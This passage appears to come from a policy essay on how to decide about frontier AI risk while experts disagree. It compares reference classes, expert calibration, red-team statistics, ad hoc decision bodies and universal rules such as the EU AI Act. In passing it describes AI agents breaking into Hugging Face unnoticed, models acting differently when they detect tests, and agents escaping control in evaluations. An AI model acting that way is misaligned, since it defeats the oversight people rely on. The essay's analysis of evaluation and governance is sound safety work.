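|---|---|---|
| Past technologies, grouped | No extinctions from 7 categories | 6.3% |
| Past technologies, one by one | No extinctions from 80 inventions | 0.6% |
| More capable species: humans only | Share of megafauna species lost | 50% |
| More capable species: great apes | The same losses, averaged over 8 species | 6.25% |
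| More capable species: primates | The same losses, averaged over 450 species | 0.11% |
| Incidents with existing AI | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | At most 0.1% |
| Product defects | Serious defects | 2.3%, if every such defect killed everyone |

An expert who starts from humans alone begins at 50%, with odds about 900 times as high as those of an expert who starts from primates. The second expert would need three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, to reach 50%. The sceptics and the worried participants in the adversarial collaboration also started from different reference classes.

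Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's class with one it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low figure. Different ways of weighting his classes give a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The comparison is useful, but choosing the weights also takes judgement, so experts who disagree about the risk can still disagree about how to weight the classes.

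Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these classes whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the same physics governs both. No known law connects the mistakes of today's AI systems to human extinction.

Carlsmith avoids reference classes by dividing the route to catastrophe into premises, giving each a probability and multiplying them. In 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He warns that the answer may depend on how many premises the analyst uses. Someone who gives no premise more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises and 28% with twelve, even if the twelve describe the same events in more detail. The method also leaves out catastrophes that could happen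 by other routes.

Very low estimates have a further weakness, because a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observe in *Probing the Improbable*. For example, an expert may calculate a risk of 0.11% from a comparison with primates but admit a 5% chance that this is the wrong comparison. If the risk would be 10% in that case, her overall estimate should be about 0.6%, more than five times her calculation, with most of it coming from the chance that the comparison is wrong.

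### Testing the experts instead

If nobody can check experts' forecasts of catastrophe, it might still be possible to test how well those experts answer other questions in their field. Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, which *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) explains and defends. An analyst asks each expert the questions of interest along with roughly ten test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will.

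For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten questions, an accurate expert should expect about one true value to fall outside the range. Three misses may be bad luck, since an accurate expert would have at least three about 7% of the time. The chance of at least five is only 0.2%. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, because an estimate that a share lies between 3% and 90% is seldom wrong but gives little information. The analyst multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff.

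In one study, nine specialists estimated the damage from species that ships had carried into North America's Great Lakes. The 13 test questions covered matters such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which the government had not yet published. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion, and only two of the nine counted toward the weighted combination. That combination scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for a simple average of all nine.

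Those specialists were not unusually bad. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05. Having experts rate one another did not help either, because the ratings reflected experience and publications rather than accuracy. This is a good reason not to rank estimates of AI risk by the fame of whoever gave them.

The evidence for Cooke's method is encouraging but indirect. In 26 of the 33 studies, his weights beat a simple average on test questions that analysts had held back when setting the weights. But analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions they need experts for. They did in only two of 45 earlier studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that an early comparison, which Cooke's weights won in 44 of 45 cases, may have favoured them. The comparison scored the weights with the same formula and test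 questions used to set them.

The method also depends on good test questions. Experts do no better than other people on general knowledge, such as the population of Venice, and their answers to such questions do not predict how well they will judge matters in their own field. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that questions from the expert's own field are preferable but can be harder to write. An analyst could write questions of this kind for some harms from AI. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a test in which security experts had to say how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year.

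Colson and Cooke's ideal subject is the toxicity of a new substance in people, which nobody has measured but somebody could in theory, and for which results from other animals may exist. Human extinction has no obvious equivalent to those animal results. An expert who correctly predicts AI's scores on a mathematics test has shown knowledge of AI's progress, but not of whether people could keep control of a far more capable system. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost unrelated to estimates of extinction risk, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would probably have changed the combined estimate very little.

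Forecasts about AI progress also tend to be wrong together. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that when test questions share a cause, one surprise can push all the answers in the same direction. A well-calibrated expert can then get a very poor score for a single mistake. The tournament's four benchmark questions had this problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different difficulty with a thought experiment. Two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to be ahead. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events, so luck hides the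 small difference between them. If both forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but the tournament had produced only 38 answers in three years.

### Why evidence about AI is slow to accumulate

Biologists could keep testing the same strain of *E. coli*, but AI developers release new models every few months. The danger from an existing model also depends on what it can do and who uses it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may present different risks once it has more powerful tools or different users.

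For example, an evaluator might start by giving a model a 50% chance of being dangerous, then lower that to 9% after a series of clean tests. The developer then replaces the model. If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the changes have made the old results irrelevant, her estimate for the new model should be about 30%. She has lost most of what she learned and must start testing again. The convergence theorems, by contrast, describe people who keep observing the same series.

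The people who know most about frontier AI often build it. Beck expected the chemist who developed a pesticide to face an ecologist with no stake in it. Molina and Rowland, who warned about CFCs, did not work for the companies that made them. In AI, outside researchers often need a company's permission to see the most important evidence, and Anthropic removed some of it from METR's report before publication.

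It is harder to say which way this biases the estimates. Employees have a financial reason to play down a danger that might stop their work. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers are more likely to overstate it, because many entered the field believing that AI could change the world, and something that powerful could also do great harm. But people who thought the risk intolerable may have refused to join the field or left it, which would lower the average estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10–25% while continuing to develop AI. These executives may not fully believe the figures, or they may think that someone else would build the technology anyway.

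Expert builders are sometimes right, as the biologists who wanted to work with recombinant DNA turned out to be. But a record without disasters, like theirs, is weaker evidence of safety if people have taken precautions. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster within ten years. If ten years pass without one, she should lower her estimate that the technology is dangerous from 50% to 33%. But if governments had adopted precautions that prevent nine disasters in ten, she should lower it only to about 49%.

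The better precautions work, the harder it is to tell whether they were needed. If no disaster follows, supporters can credit the rules, opponents can say there was never any danger, and the record is consistent with both claims. The ozone dispute avoided this problem because scientists had measured the damage, and the chlorine causing it, before the limits on CFCs took effect. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA in stages, so biologists could watch for harm as they went, but this approach works only if people can survive and reverse a failure.

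### Incidents, demonstrations and tests

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from more familiar dangers only in degree. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks often have to work with rough, contested probabilities. This is a good argument against ignoring AI risk for lack of statistics. But shuttles had already flown 24 times, and engineers had found damaged seals after several flights, so they were judging a known fault in a familiar machine.

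AI's closest equivalents to damaged seals are incidents, laboratory demonstrations and test results. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can attack a company without their developer's knowledge, but not how often this happens. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of AI agents going wrong, warns that these reports do not show how much people were using the agents. Ten incidents in a thousand uses would be far more alarming than ten in a billion. The registry also separates harm that has occurred from failures that researchers have only demonstrated.

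A demonstration can be strong evidence of what a system can do. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a procedure gives a false alarm only 1% of the time, a harmful result that researchers can reproduce is 100 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it. Two experts who disagreed about the ability should then disagree much less. They could still disagree about how often a model would behave this way outside the laboratory.

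Tests that find nothing wrong are harder to interpret. In red-teaming, evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculates how much we learn if a model answers every test prompt harmlessly. The calculation compares a model that gives harmful answers at some rate with one that does so half as often. If p is the higher rate and n the number of independent prompts, then:

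likelihood ratio = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| Higher rate of harmful answers | How much 520 harmless answers shift the odds towards the safer model | Harmless answers needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 times | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

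A clean result is therefore good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. An expert who saw a 10% chance that the true rate was 1 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 2,000, would lower that estimate only to 7.9% after 520 harmless answers. A single harmful answer shifts belief more than a clean result does for harms this rare, but less for a harm that should appear in 1% of answers.

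Even these figures are optimistic, because evaluators often write many versions of the same prompt. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the test gives about as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts. Real users may also ask different things than the evaluators did. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that severe risks may appear only in a few unusual situations, which testers could easily miss.

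Skilled attackers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the team fails once, the odds shift ninefold towards safety, about as much as 4,400 prompts would shift them for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But evaluators can learn the 90% figure only by trying the method on a model they know has the dangerous ability. They can build such models for some abilities, but nobody has one known to be capable of ending human control. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a clean result less informative.

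Published tests often leave out the data other researchers need to calculate a rate. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 102 evaluations of AI agents escaping human control. Only 26 released enough step-by-step data to estimate the danger per attempt. Just 23 distinguished attempts that safeguards blocked from attempts that succeeded, and 79 did not separate agents that had failed from agents that had run out of time or resources. Developers could fix most of these gaps by publishing more data.

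Even with better reporting, someone would still have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from test results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on specialists to judge how much a given level of ability would add to a given danger. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes experts making such estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. One expert gave the same answer for every test task in a category, even though success at harder tasks should suggest a greater danger. Ransomware attacks happen all the time, so researchers can eventually check these estimates, but they cannot check estimates of extinction risk in the same way.

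### What each theory still explains

Beck's account of who gets to define a risk still fits AI well. People disagree about which tests count as proof, whether companies may keep the results to themselves, and how much reassurance the public should demand. His account of dissent fits less well, because he thought experts would divide as research uncovered a technology's side effects. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe already ranged from 0% to 100% in 2023, when they had no catastrophe or even a near miss to study.

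The mathematics behind the convergence theorems explains this better. When every finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1, people who update by Bayes' theorem stay near their starting points, which depend heavily on the reference class they choose. Someone who starts from mammoths and someone who starts from the usual pace of technological change can reason carefully for months and still disagree. But the theorems cannot be used to determine which starting point is right, or whether enough evidence will arrive in time.

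If this explanation is correct, experts should agree fairly quickly about what AI systems can do, and much more slowly, if at all, about the chance of a catastrophe. A serious accident that people survived could change this by giving experts a common event to investigate, though they might still interpret it differently, as nuclear engineers did after Three Mile Island.

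## The case for decision bodies set up case by case

Governments cannot put off every decision about AI until the experts agree. When a government allows or blocks a model's release while experts are still arguing about the danger, it has in effect decided whether the model is safe enough. Somebody has to justify that decision, even though the science does not settle it.

One proposal is to set up an ad hoc decision institution, a body created for the case at hand, such as a commission, a citizens' panel or a special parliamentary debate. People are asked to accept its ruling because they accept how the body reached it, and the ruling stays open to revision. The reasoning behind this proposal comes from reflexive modernization, a research programme that *The theory of reflexive modernization* (Beck, Bonß and Lau, 2003) presented to English-speaking readers.

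### Why somebody still has to draw the line

Beck and Lau start from the idea that institutions use boundaries to decide who is responsible for what. A hospital has different duties to a living patient and a dead one, and a government may owe people more after a flood that its own engineers caused than after a natural one. As long as scientists could say which side of a boundary a case fell on, officials only had to apply the answer.

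Officials still need a boundary after it has become unclear. A child may have one woman who supplied the egg, another who gave birth and a third who is bringing the child up. Biologists can explain what each woman contributed, but if the three disagree, a court still has to decide which of them is the mother. Beck and Lau conclude that the harder a boundary is to justify, the greater the need for people to decide where it lies. They think postmodern writers noticed that old boundaries were dissolving but overlooked this need. They raise a similar objection to the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who wanted to give up the sharp division between nature and society. Without any such division, they say, people would be responsible either for everything that happens or for nothing.

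If scientists cannot determine where the line belongs, its justification has to come from political procedures and values. Since nobody can show that the line is in the right place, nobody should treat it as final.

This is a good argument for provisional rulings, but it does not show that each case needs its own body. A parliament could pass one rule for every developer and review it every two years, which would be provisional too. The argument for case-by-case bodies also depends on the cases differing so much that a single rule would often be wrong. That is plausible for AI, because the danger from a model depends on its tools and users, but it is less plausible when three companies release similar chatbots in the same month.

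Even if this argument is right, science still matters, because experts who disagree about where a line belongs may agree about many places where it does not. Doctors have argued about the exact moment of death, but they all agree that a patient who is talking is alive. A decision body therefore has to find out which options the experts have ruled out before it chooses among the rest.

### How institutions have decided without certainty

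Beck and Lau's research centre, run by four universities in and around Munich, had about sixteen projects on subjects from medicine to family life. Drawing on these projects, they listed eight ways people deal with a boundary that has become unclear.

Sometimes several definitions are valid at once. Doctors can define death as the end of heartbeat or as the end of brain function, and the second is the one that matters for transplants. Doctors had disagreed about the moment of death before, but they had assumed that science could in principle identify it. Beck and Lau think that by using two definitions, doctors have implicitly accepted that the choice between them is partly practical. The definitions don't contradict each other as long as each is used only in its own area.

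A government could do something similar with AI by applying one standard of "safe enough" to models inside a laboratory and a stricter one to models on public release. But this would work only if the two areas stayed separate. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a model that would have come under the laboratory standard did harm outside the laboratory.

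People may also compromise by writing two conflicting principles into one rule, rather than meeting halfway between two figures as they can in a wage settlement. Beck and Lau's example is German abortion law, which forbids abortion in general but lifts the ban in certain circumstances. In practice, the woman's own account of her situation counts in judging those circumstances, alongside the views of experts. Such a compromise tends to last, since any amendment would reopen the conflict, but its effect can change a great deal if people start to read the exceptions differently. A ban on AI systems that can attack computer networks, with an exception for defensive research, would have the same weakness, because whoever decided what counted as defensive would have most of the power over what the ban allowed.

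In a third response, which Beck and Lau call "reflexive decisionism", people keep an existing boundary although they know that science no longer justifies it. For example, some opponents of wider embryo research want to keep the established definition of when life begins, however much experts disagree about it, because they expect the next, more liberal limit to be harder to defend. Religious believers might support the same definition because they think it is true, whereas reflexive decisionists only claim that people are better off with a limit than without one.

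Arbitrary limits are hard to avoid in regulating AI. Suppose a regulator requires an outside review of any AI agent that can work unaided for ten hours. Nobody could show that an agent is safe at nine hours and dangerous at ten. But if the regulator raises the limit to twelve hours when one developer complains, it will have no better reason to refuse the next developer, who wants fourteen.

This reasoning can protect a badly chosen limit as well as a good one. It also conflicts with the promise to revise rulings, because opponents can call any revision the first step down a slippery slope. Beck and Lau say it is hard to predict whether such limits will hold, since that depends on who would gain from moving them and how much power those people have. A decision body can reduce the conflict by saying in advance what evidence would make it move the limit. For example, the regulator might commit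 to reconsidering the ten-hour limit once a year of test results has been published, and for no other reason.

The remaining responses are less useful as models, but some contain warnings. In several workplaces, people had begun to value workers' practical experience alongside scientific knowledge, but only when someone could express it in scientific form. Under that condition, the British farm workers who complained about herbicides would have been heard only after someone had turned their experience into data. In competitive sport, the line between doped and clean athletes is in danger because experts agree that in many cases no test can detect the difference. A ruling on AI that depends on telling safe models from dangerous ones could fail in the same way if models learn to behave well whenever they detect a test.

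Beck and Lau also looked for cases in which all options counted as equally good and people just picked one. They found no pure examples, and they suggest that such an arrangement would give officials no grounds for a decision. This supports their claim that blurred boundaries force decisions. But their list of what institutions did doesn't show how well it worked, and they say it is still unclear whether these are lasting solutions or a passing phase.

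### Ethics councils in Germany and Austria

Stem cell research offers a detailed example of such a decision. Scientists obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying human embryos, and in 2001 Germany had to decide whether its researchers could import the cells. Two expert bodies advised on the question. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had set up one of them, the National Ethics Council, that year, and the other was a study commission of the German parliament. Both were split when they reported in late November, with most of the council in favour of imports and most of the commission against.

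Parliament debated the question on 30 January 2002 and let members vote according to their consciences. It did not follow its own commission. It allowed researchers to import stem cells only if the cells had originated before January 2002, so that nobody abroad would have a reason to destroy more embryos for German laboratories. Someone who thinks that destroying an embryo is wrong has little reason to care about the date, and Bogner and Menz observe in *Bioethical Controversies and Policy Advice* that the compromise had neither the logic of the liberal position nor the moral consistency of the opposing one.

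The two bodies added hardly any arguments that people had not already heard on talk shows, yet politicians could not decently have decided before the bodies reported. Bogner and Menz argue that the reports signalled that it was time to decide. The experts' disagreement also helped the politicians, because people regard a decision as political only if it could have gone the other way, and the disagreement made it obvious that this one could. If the experts had been unanimous, parliament would have seemed only to carry out their instructions. In the 1960s, the sociologist Helmut Schelsky had predicted a "technical state" of this kind, in which politicians would have nothing left to decide.

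Austria had a similar commission, which also split. Its chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, appointed 19 experts in 2001, and they considered whether Austria should support European Union funding for research on embryonic stem cells. The first part of their statement was unanimous. It warned against raising early hopes of cures, for example, and opposed cloning to produce children. The statement then set out two positions, one supporting funding under strict conditions, including a cut-off date like Germany's, and the other opposing it. The choice then passed to the minister who represented Austria in Brussels.

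German politicians treated the experts' disagreement as the start of a political debate. Austrian politicians have usually preferred to say that they are following their bioethics commission. The commission is seldom unanimous on such questions, so they combine compatible parts of the majority and minority opinions and present the result as an overall consensus, which lets them make the decision without appearing to.

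The German way is better for anyone who wants rulings to stay open to revision. Voters who disliked the 2002 compromise knew that parliament was responsible and could change the law. When politicians claim to be following the experts, an opponent first has to show that the experts never agreed. Still, this comparison covers only two neighbouring countries and a few questions in bioethics, and other differences between the countries may matter more.

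The Austrian commission also shows how easily the person who wants a ruling can influence it. Schüssel chose all 19 members, officially for their specialised knowledge, but the members themselves could not tell Bogner and Menz why they in particular had been chosen. One represented the drug company Novartis. Organisations of disabled people objected that those affected by the decisions were missing, and within months they had founded a rival commission to advise the government. The rival commission had no official standing, but it made the selection of the first one's members a public issue, which may be the most outsiders can do once the appointments are over. It would be safer to publish the selection criteria beforehand and let several institutions nominate members.

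A permanent regulator can also fall under an industry's influence. But a body set up for one case is exposed to influence through the choice of its members, because whoever appoints them already knows the question and can usually guess how each candidate will answer.

### When dissent becomes routine

Bogner and Menz use these councils to criticise Beck, who hoped that public disputes between experts and counter-experts would make modern societies reconsider the path they were on. They reply that counter-experts have since gained public money, institutions and career paths of their own, and have become part of what Bogner and Menz call the "dissonant background choir of modernisation". Politicians expect them to object, invite them to do so, and then decide. Bogner and Menz therefore argue that Beck underrates how far institutions can calm a conflict by giving dissent a regular place.

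The evidence for this is mostly interpretation. Bogner and Menz interviewed members of the Austrian commission and analysed its work, but they did not measure whether people were less angry afterwards. They may also be generalising from a subject that suits their argument, since Germans kept fighting bitterly over nuclear waste long after critics of nuclear power had their own institutes.

If they are right, though, a case-by-case body's ability to calm disputes is also a danger. Calming a dispute is useful when it concerns values, since no later measurement will show that parliament, for example, was mistaken about the moral status of an embryo. But experts on AI disagree partly about facts, such as whether developers could regain control of a system that resisted being shut down. A panel of nine might give two seats to people who expect a catastrophe, print their minority opinion and approve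 the model. The procedure may be fair and the public may be satisfied, but the model will be as dangerous as before.

A body that rules on factual questions therefore needs a way to find out when it was wrong. It could ask both the majority and the minority to state in their opinions what they expect to happen in the next year if the model is released, and then compare those forecasts with events.

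### Asilomar as a model

People who want AI researchers to govern themselves often cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. It was an unusual decision body because most of the people deciding wanted to do the experiments, and they had no legal power over anyone.

They partly made up for this with a sensible rule. They graded the experiments by suspected danger and demanded stricter precautions for the more worrying ones, rather than voting on whether the technique was safe. A biologist who thought the fears were absurd could start low-risk work at once, and an alarmed one could see that the riskiest experiments were still on hold, so neither had to persuade the other. Dryzek and Niemeyer would call this agreement on the policy without agreement on the beliefs behind it.

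The rule gained some force because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took it over. Berg's 1974 letter had also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, which first met right after Asilomar. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities that ignored them could lose their federal grants, but private companies could choose whether to follow them.

One objection to temporary bodies is that they break up before they learn anything. The people at Asilomar went home after a few days, and if nobody had replaced them, the precautions of 1975 might have stayed in place out of habit or disappeared from neglect. But the NIH committee continued for more than forty years, so there were people whose job was to notice that the feared accidents had not happened and to relax the rules in stages. The success came from both the temporary meeting and the permanent committee that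 followed it.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a process closer to a jury. In 1976 its council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city and asked a board of residents, none of whom did such research, to advise on them. The residents spent several months questioning scientists on both sides, and early in 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council turned the advice into local law.

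The residents had reached a ruling that most people in the city could accept, though it did not settle the scientific dispute. Critics could not easily say that the biologists had ruled in their own favour. But this is only one case, and because it ended much as the universities wanted, it doesn't show what would have happened if the board had said no. A city's ruling also has limited reach, because a company told to stop there can move to another city.

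This approach is harder to apply to AI in 2026 than it was to recombinant DNA, partly because more money is at stake and feedback is slower. Another difference is that biologists could easily recognise and postpone their riskiest work, whereas an AI developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, possibly at great expense.

### Who decides about AI, and with what power

To judge any body of this kind, it helps to ask who makes the decision, what evidence they can see, and what they can do if someone ignores them.

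| Case | Who decided | Evidence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| German stem cell imports, 2002 | Parliament, after two divided councils | Ethical arguments already in public debate | National law |
| Austrian position on EU funding | A minister, after a divided commission | Much the same | A voice in a European decision |
| Asilomar, 1975 | The scientists who attended | Informed guesses | Peer pressure, then NIH grants |
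| Cambridge, 1976–77 | The city council, advised by residents | Testimony from scientists on both sides | Local law |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | METR on its findings, Anthropic on publication | Company data, partly withheld from readers | None over the company's research |

The last case comes closest to an outside inquiry into a frontier AI developer. METR's researchers had better evidence than any outside critic, but Anthropic withheld part of it from readers, so neither alarmed nor sceptical readers could check METR's conclusion about the speed of Anthropic's research. METR could describe its findings, but Anthropic had no obligation to act on them.

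An evaluator inside a company may also become too close to it. Anyone who depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it, even if no one mentions this. The risk is smaller if a third party, such as a government or a court, decides what the evaluator may see and what must remain secret. Trade secrets are a fair reason to keep some facts from competitors, but not from a small body whose members have signed confidentiality agreements.

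Voluntary slowdowns do worse on all three questions. After Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace in September, the companies' executives still decided whether to slow down. They would judge the danger from their own data and could speed up again whenever they liked. A company has complete power over its own models, which is why Geoffrey Irving could argue that the developers might simply stop, but it has no power over a competitor that carries on. The pacing tools that *Pacing the Frontier* asked for would also help a decision body, since it can't order a slowdown that nobody can verify.

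The break-in at Hugging Face would have suited a different kind of body, one that investigates accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a good model. Its permanent staff open a separate inquiry for each crash, and it can compel people to hand over documents and give evidence. It sends its recommendations to the agencies that make the rules and cannot make rules itself, so its investigators have no past regulations of their own to defend. Such a board could establish how the agents got out, why nobody noticed and which safeguard would have stopped them, even if experts disagreed about extinction. The Storm King dispute ended in a similar way, once the parties turned to harm they could observe.

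### Inconsistent rulings and late ones

Whether to release a particular model is a much harder question for a temporary panel, because the answer may depend on who happens to sit on it. Suppose a panel of nine experts restricts a model whenever most of its members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% of researchers gave a chance that high. Two such panels drawn at random from researchers like these would give opposite rulings about half the time.

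| Share of experts who put the risk at 10% or more | Chance that two random panels of nine disagree |
|---|---|
| 51% | 50% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 80% | 4% |

Larger panels hardly help when opinion is so evenly split. If 51% of the field is on one side, two panels of 101 members each would still disagree 49% of the time. Rulings are least consistent where experts are most divided, and those are the cases people propose such panels for. Two developers with equally dangerous models could get different rulings, and the one that lost would reasonably feel cheated.

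Members of a real panel would talk to each other before voting, which might make the outcome more or less predictable. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, weeks of discussion changed people's views very little, so it would be unwise to rely on discussion to make outcomes predictable. Panels could instead follow earlier rulings unless they explain in writing why the new case is different, as judges do in many countries. This would make their decisions more consistent and preserve what earlier panels learned. After fifty rulings, though, the precedents would be much like a general rule.

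A panel might also ask a question on which its members are less divided. Some sceptics in the same collaboration wanted governments to take even a 1% chance very seriously. A panel that asked whether a model should have more safeguards before release might get a clear majority, even if its members' risk estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

For AI, the most serious objection to setting up a body for each case is delay. Germany began debating stem cells in 2001 and had a law by mid-2002. The delay did little harm because embryonic stem cells changed little in that time. A panel that took a year to assess an AI model would be ruling on a product that its maker had already replaced, perhaps twice.

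The obvious remedy is to give the panel a deadline and have its ruling expire when the developer substantially changes the model. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic suggest that a small team with good access can finish a serious inquiry within three months. The procedure also needs a default for when the panel misses its deadline. The developer gains by answering questions slowly if the default allows release, while opponents of the model gain by asking for another study if the default delays it. Whoever sets the default therefore makes part of the decision in every later case.

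## The case for rules that bind every developer

Supporters of universal rules want to settle much more in advance than a panel's deadline and default. A universal rule applies equally to every case in its class. For example, a law might require every large AI developer to report a serious accident within three days. A legislature can pass such a law before experts agree on the risk of catastrophe, because people who put that risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% may both want to hear about accidents.

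### What a common rule offers

Under a rule, the outcome does not depend on who sits on a panel. For example, a rule might require an outside audit of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The threshold may be in the wrong place, but each developer can check that its rivals face the same one.

A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model before it learns what the model can do, and a panel could not rule on the model until then. But the company chooses how much computing to use before training starts. If its duties depend on that amount, it knows them from the start and can look for testers during training.

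Officials who judge one model at a time face a single company with a lot to lose. The company knows better than they do what a safeguard would cost, so if it says the safeguard would ruin it, they will find this hard to disprove. Most of the people the safeguard would protect don't know about the discussion. An official who applies a fixed rule can make far fewer concessions. To get the rule relaxed, the company has to persuade the legislature to change the law, and that change would help its competitors too.

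The argument from competition is probably the one that matters most for AI. Imagine two developers that each expect a profit of 100. Testing a model properly costs 10. A developer that skips the tests while its rival carries them out releases first and takes 20 of the rival's profit. Each skipped test also makes an accident more likely, and because an accident would turn the public against the whole industry, it costs both developers 15 on average. These figures are invented, and they give the following profits for one of the two:

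| | Its rival tests | Its rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 90 | 55 |
| It skips the tests | 105 | 70 |

Each developer earns 15 more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip and earn 70 each, although each would earn 90 if both tested. A promise to test does not help, because each still gains 15 by breaking it, and voluntary pauses have the same weakness. A law that fines each developer more than 15 for skipping makes testing the better choice for both, so they could sensibly lobby for it even though it restricts them.

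The fine has to apply to every serious competitor. If it applies to only one, that developer tests and earns 55 while the other skips testing and earns 105. The argument also depends on the assumption that careful testing loses customers. A bank choosing an AI system might pay extra for a well-tested one, and in markets like that the law is less needed.

### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow worked out the economics of choosing between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because drivers can find out what it forbids before they set off, while a ban on driving "too fast" is a standard because a court decides what it means afterward. A panel that asks whether a finished model is "safe enough" also applies a standard, since the developer learns what the phrase means only after paying to train the model.

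Kaplow mainly argues that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. Lawmakers who write a rule must research the question thoroughly even if only one case comes up. Under a standard, they can leave the research until a case arrives, but then somebody has to do it again for each case. A rule therefore saves work when many similar cases arise.

To take another invented example, a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply to each case. A case-by-case body costs 10 to set up and 30 for each ruling. After n cases the rule is cheaper if:

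1,000 + n < 10 + 30n

This holds when n is greater than 34.1, so the rule is cheaper from the 35th case.

| Number of cases | One lasting rule | Case-by-case rulings | A rule rewritten every 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 40 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 1,020 | 610 | 1,020 |
| 34 | 1,034 | 1,030 | 2,034 |
| 35 | 1,035 | 1,060 | 2,035 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 3,010 | 5,100 |

If lawmakers have to rewrite the rule from scratch every 20 cases, it never becomes cheaper than ruling on each case separately. Each version costs 1,020 to write and use, whereas 20 more rulings cost 600.

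Developers have costs as well. Suppose each spends 5 to look up the rule, but 20 on lawyers to predict how a panel will decide. The rule is then cheaper from the 23rd case onward. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A developer that can't predict a panel's decision may take too few precautions, or pay for some the panel wouldn't have required.

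It is unclear whether frontier AI produces enough similar cases to justify a rule. If eight developers each released five models a year, the rule in the first example would become cheaper than individual rulings within eleven months. But if new kinds of model forced lawmakers to start again every six months, each version would cover only 20 cases, too few to make the rule cheaper. Much depends on whether lawmakers would have to start again or could revise the existing rule. If each revision cost 300 instead of 1,000, the rule would have cost 1,660 after 60 cases, compared with 1,810 for individual rulings.

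The example also leaves out wrong decisions. After the initial costs, a rule saves 29 on each case, so if its mistakes do 30 more harm per case than a panel's would, the saving disappears. Kaplow treats crudeness as a separate matter from timing, which challenges the common assumption that rules must make more mistakes because they are crude. A detailed rule could set different duties for chatbots, coding agents and systems that design proteins, while a panel could ask the same simple question about all of them. The detailed rule would cost more to write, though, and would probably go out of date sooner.

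### What current laws fix in advance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the widest reach of the laws on frontier models. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the company used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model, the model is presumed under Article 51 to pose "systemic risk". The company must then also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

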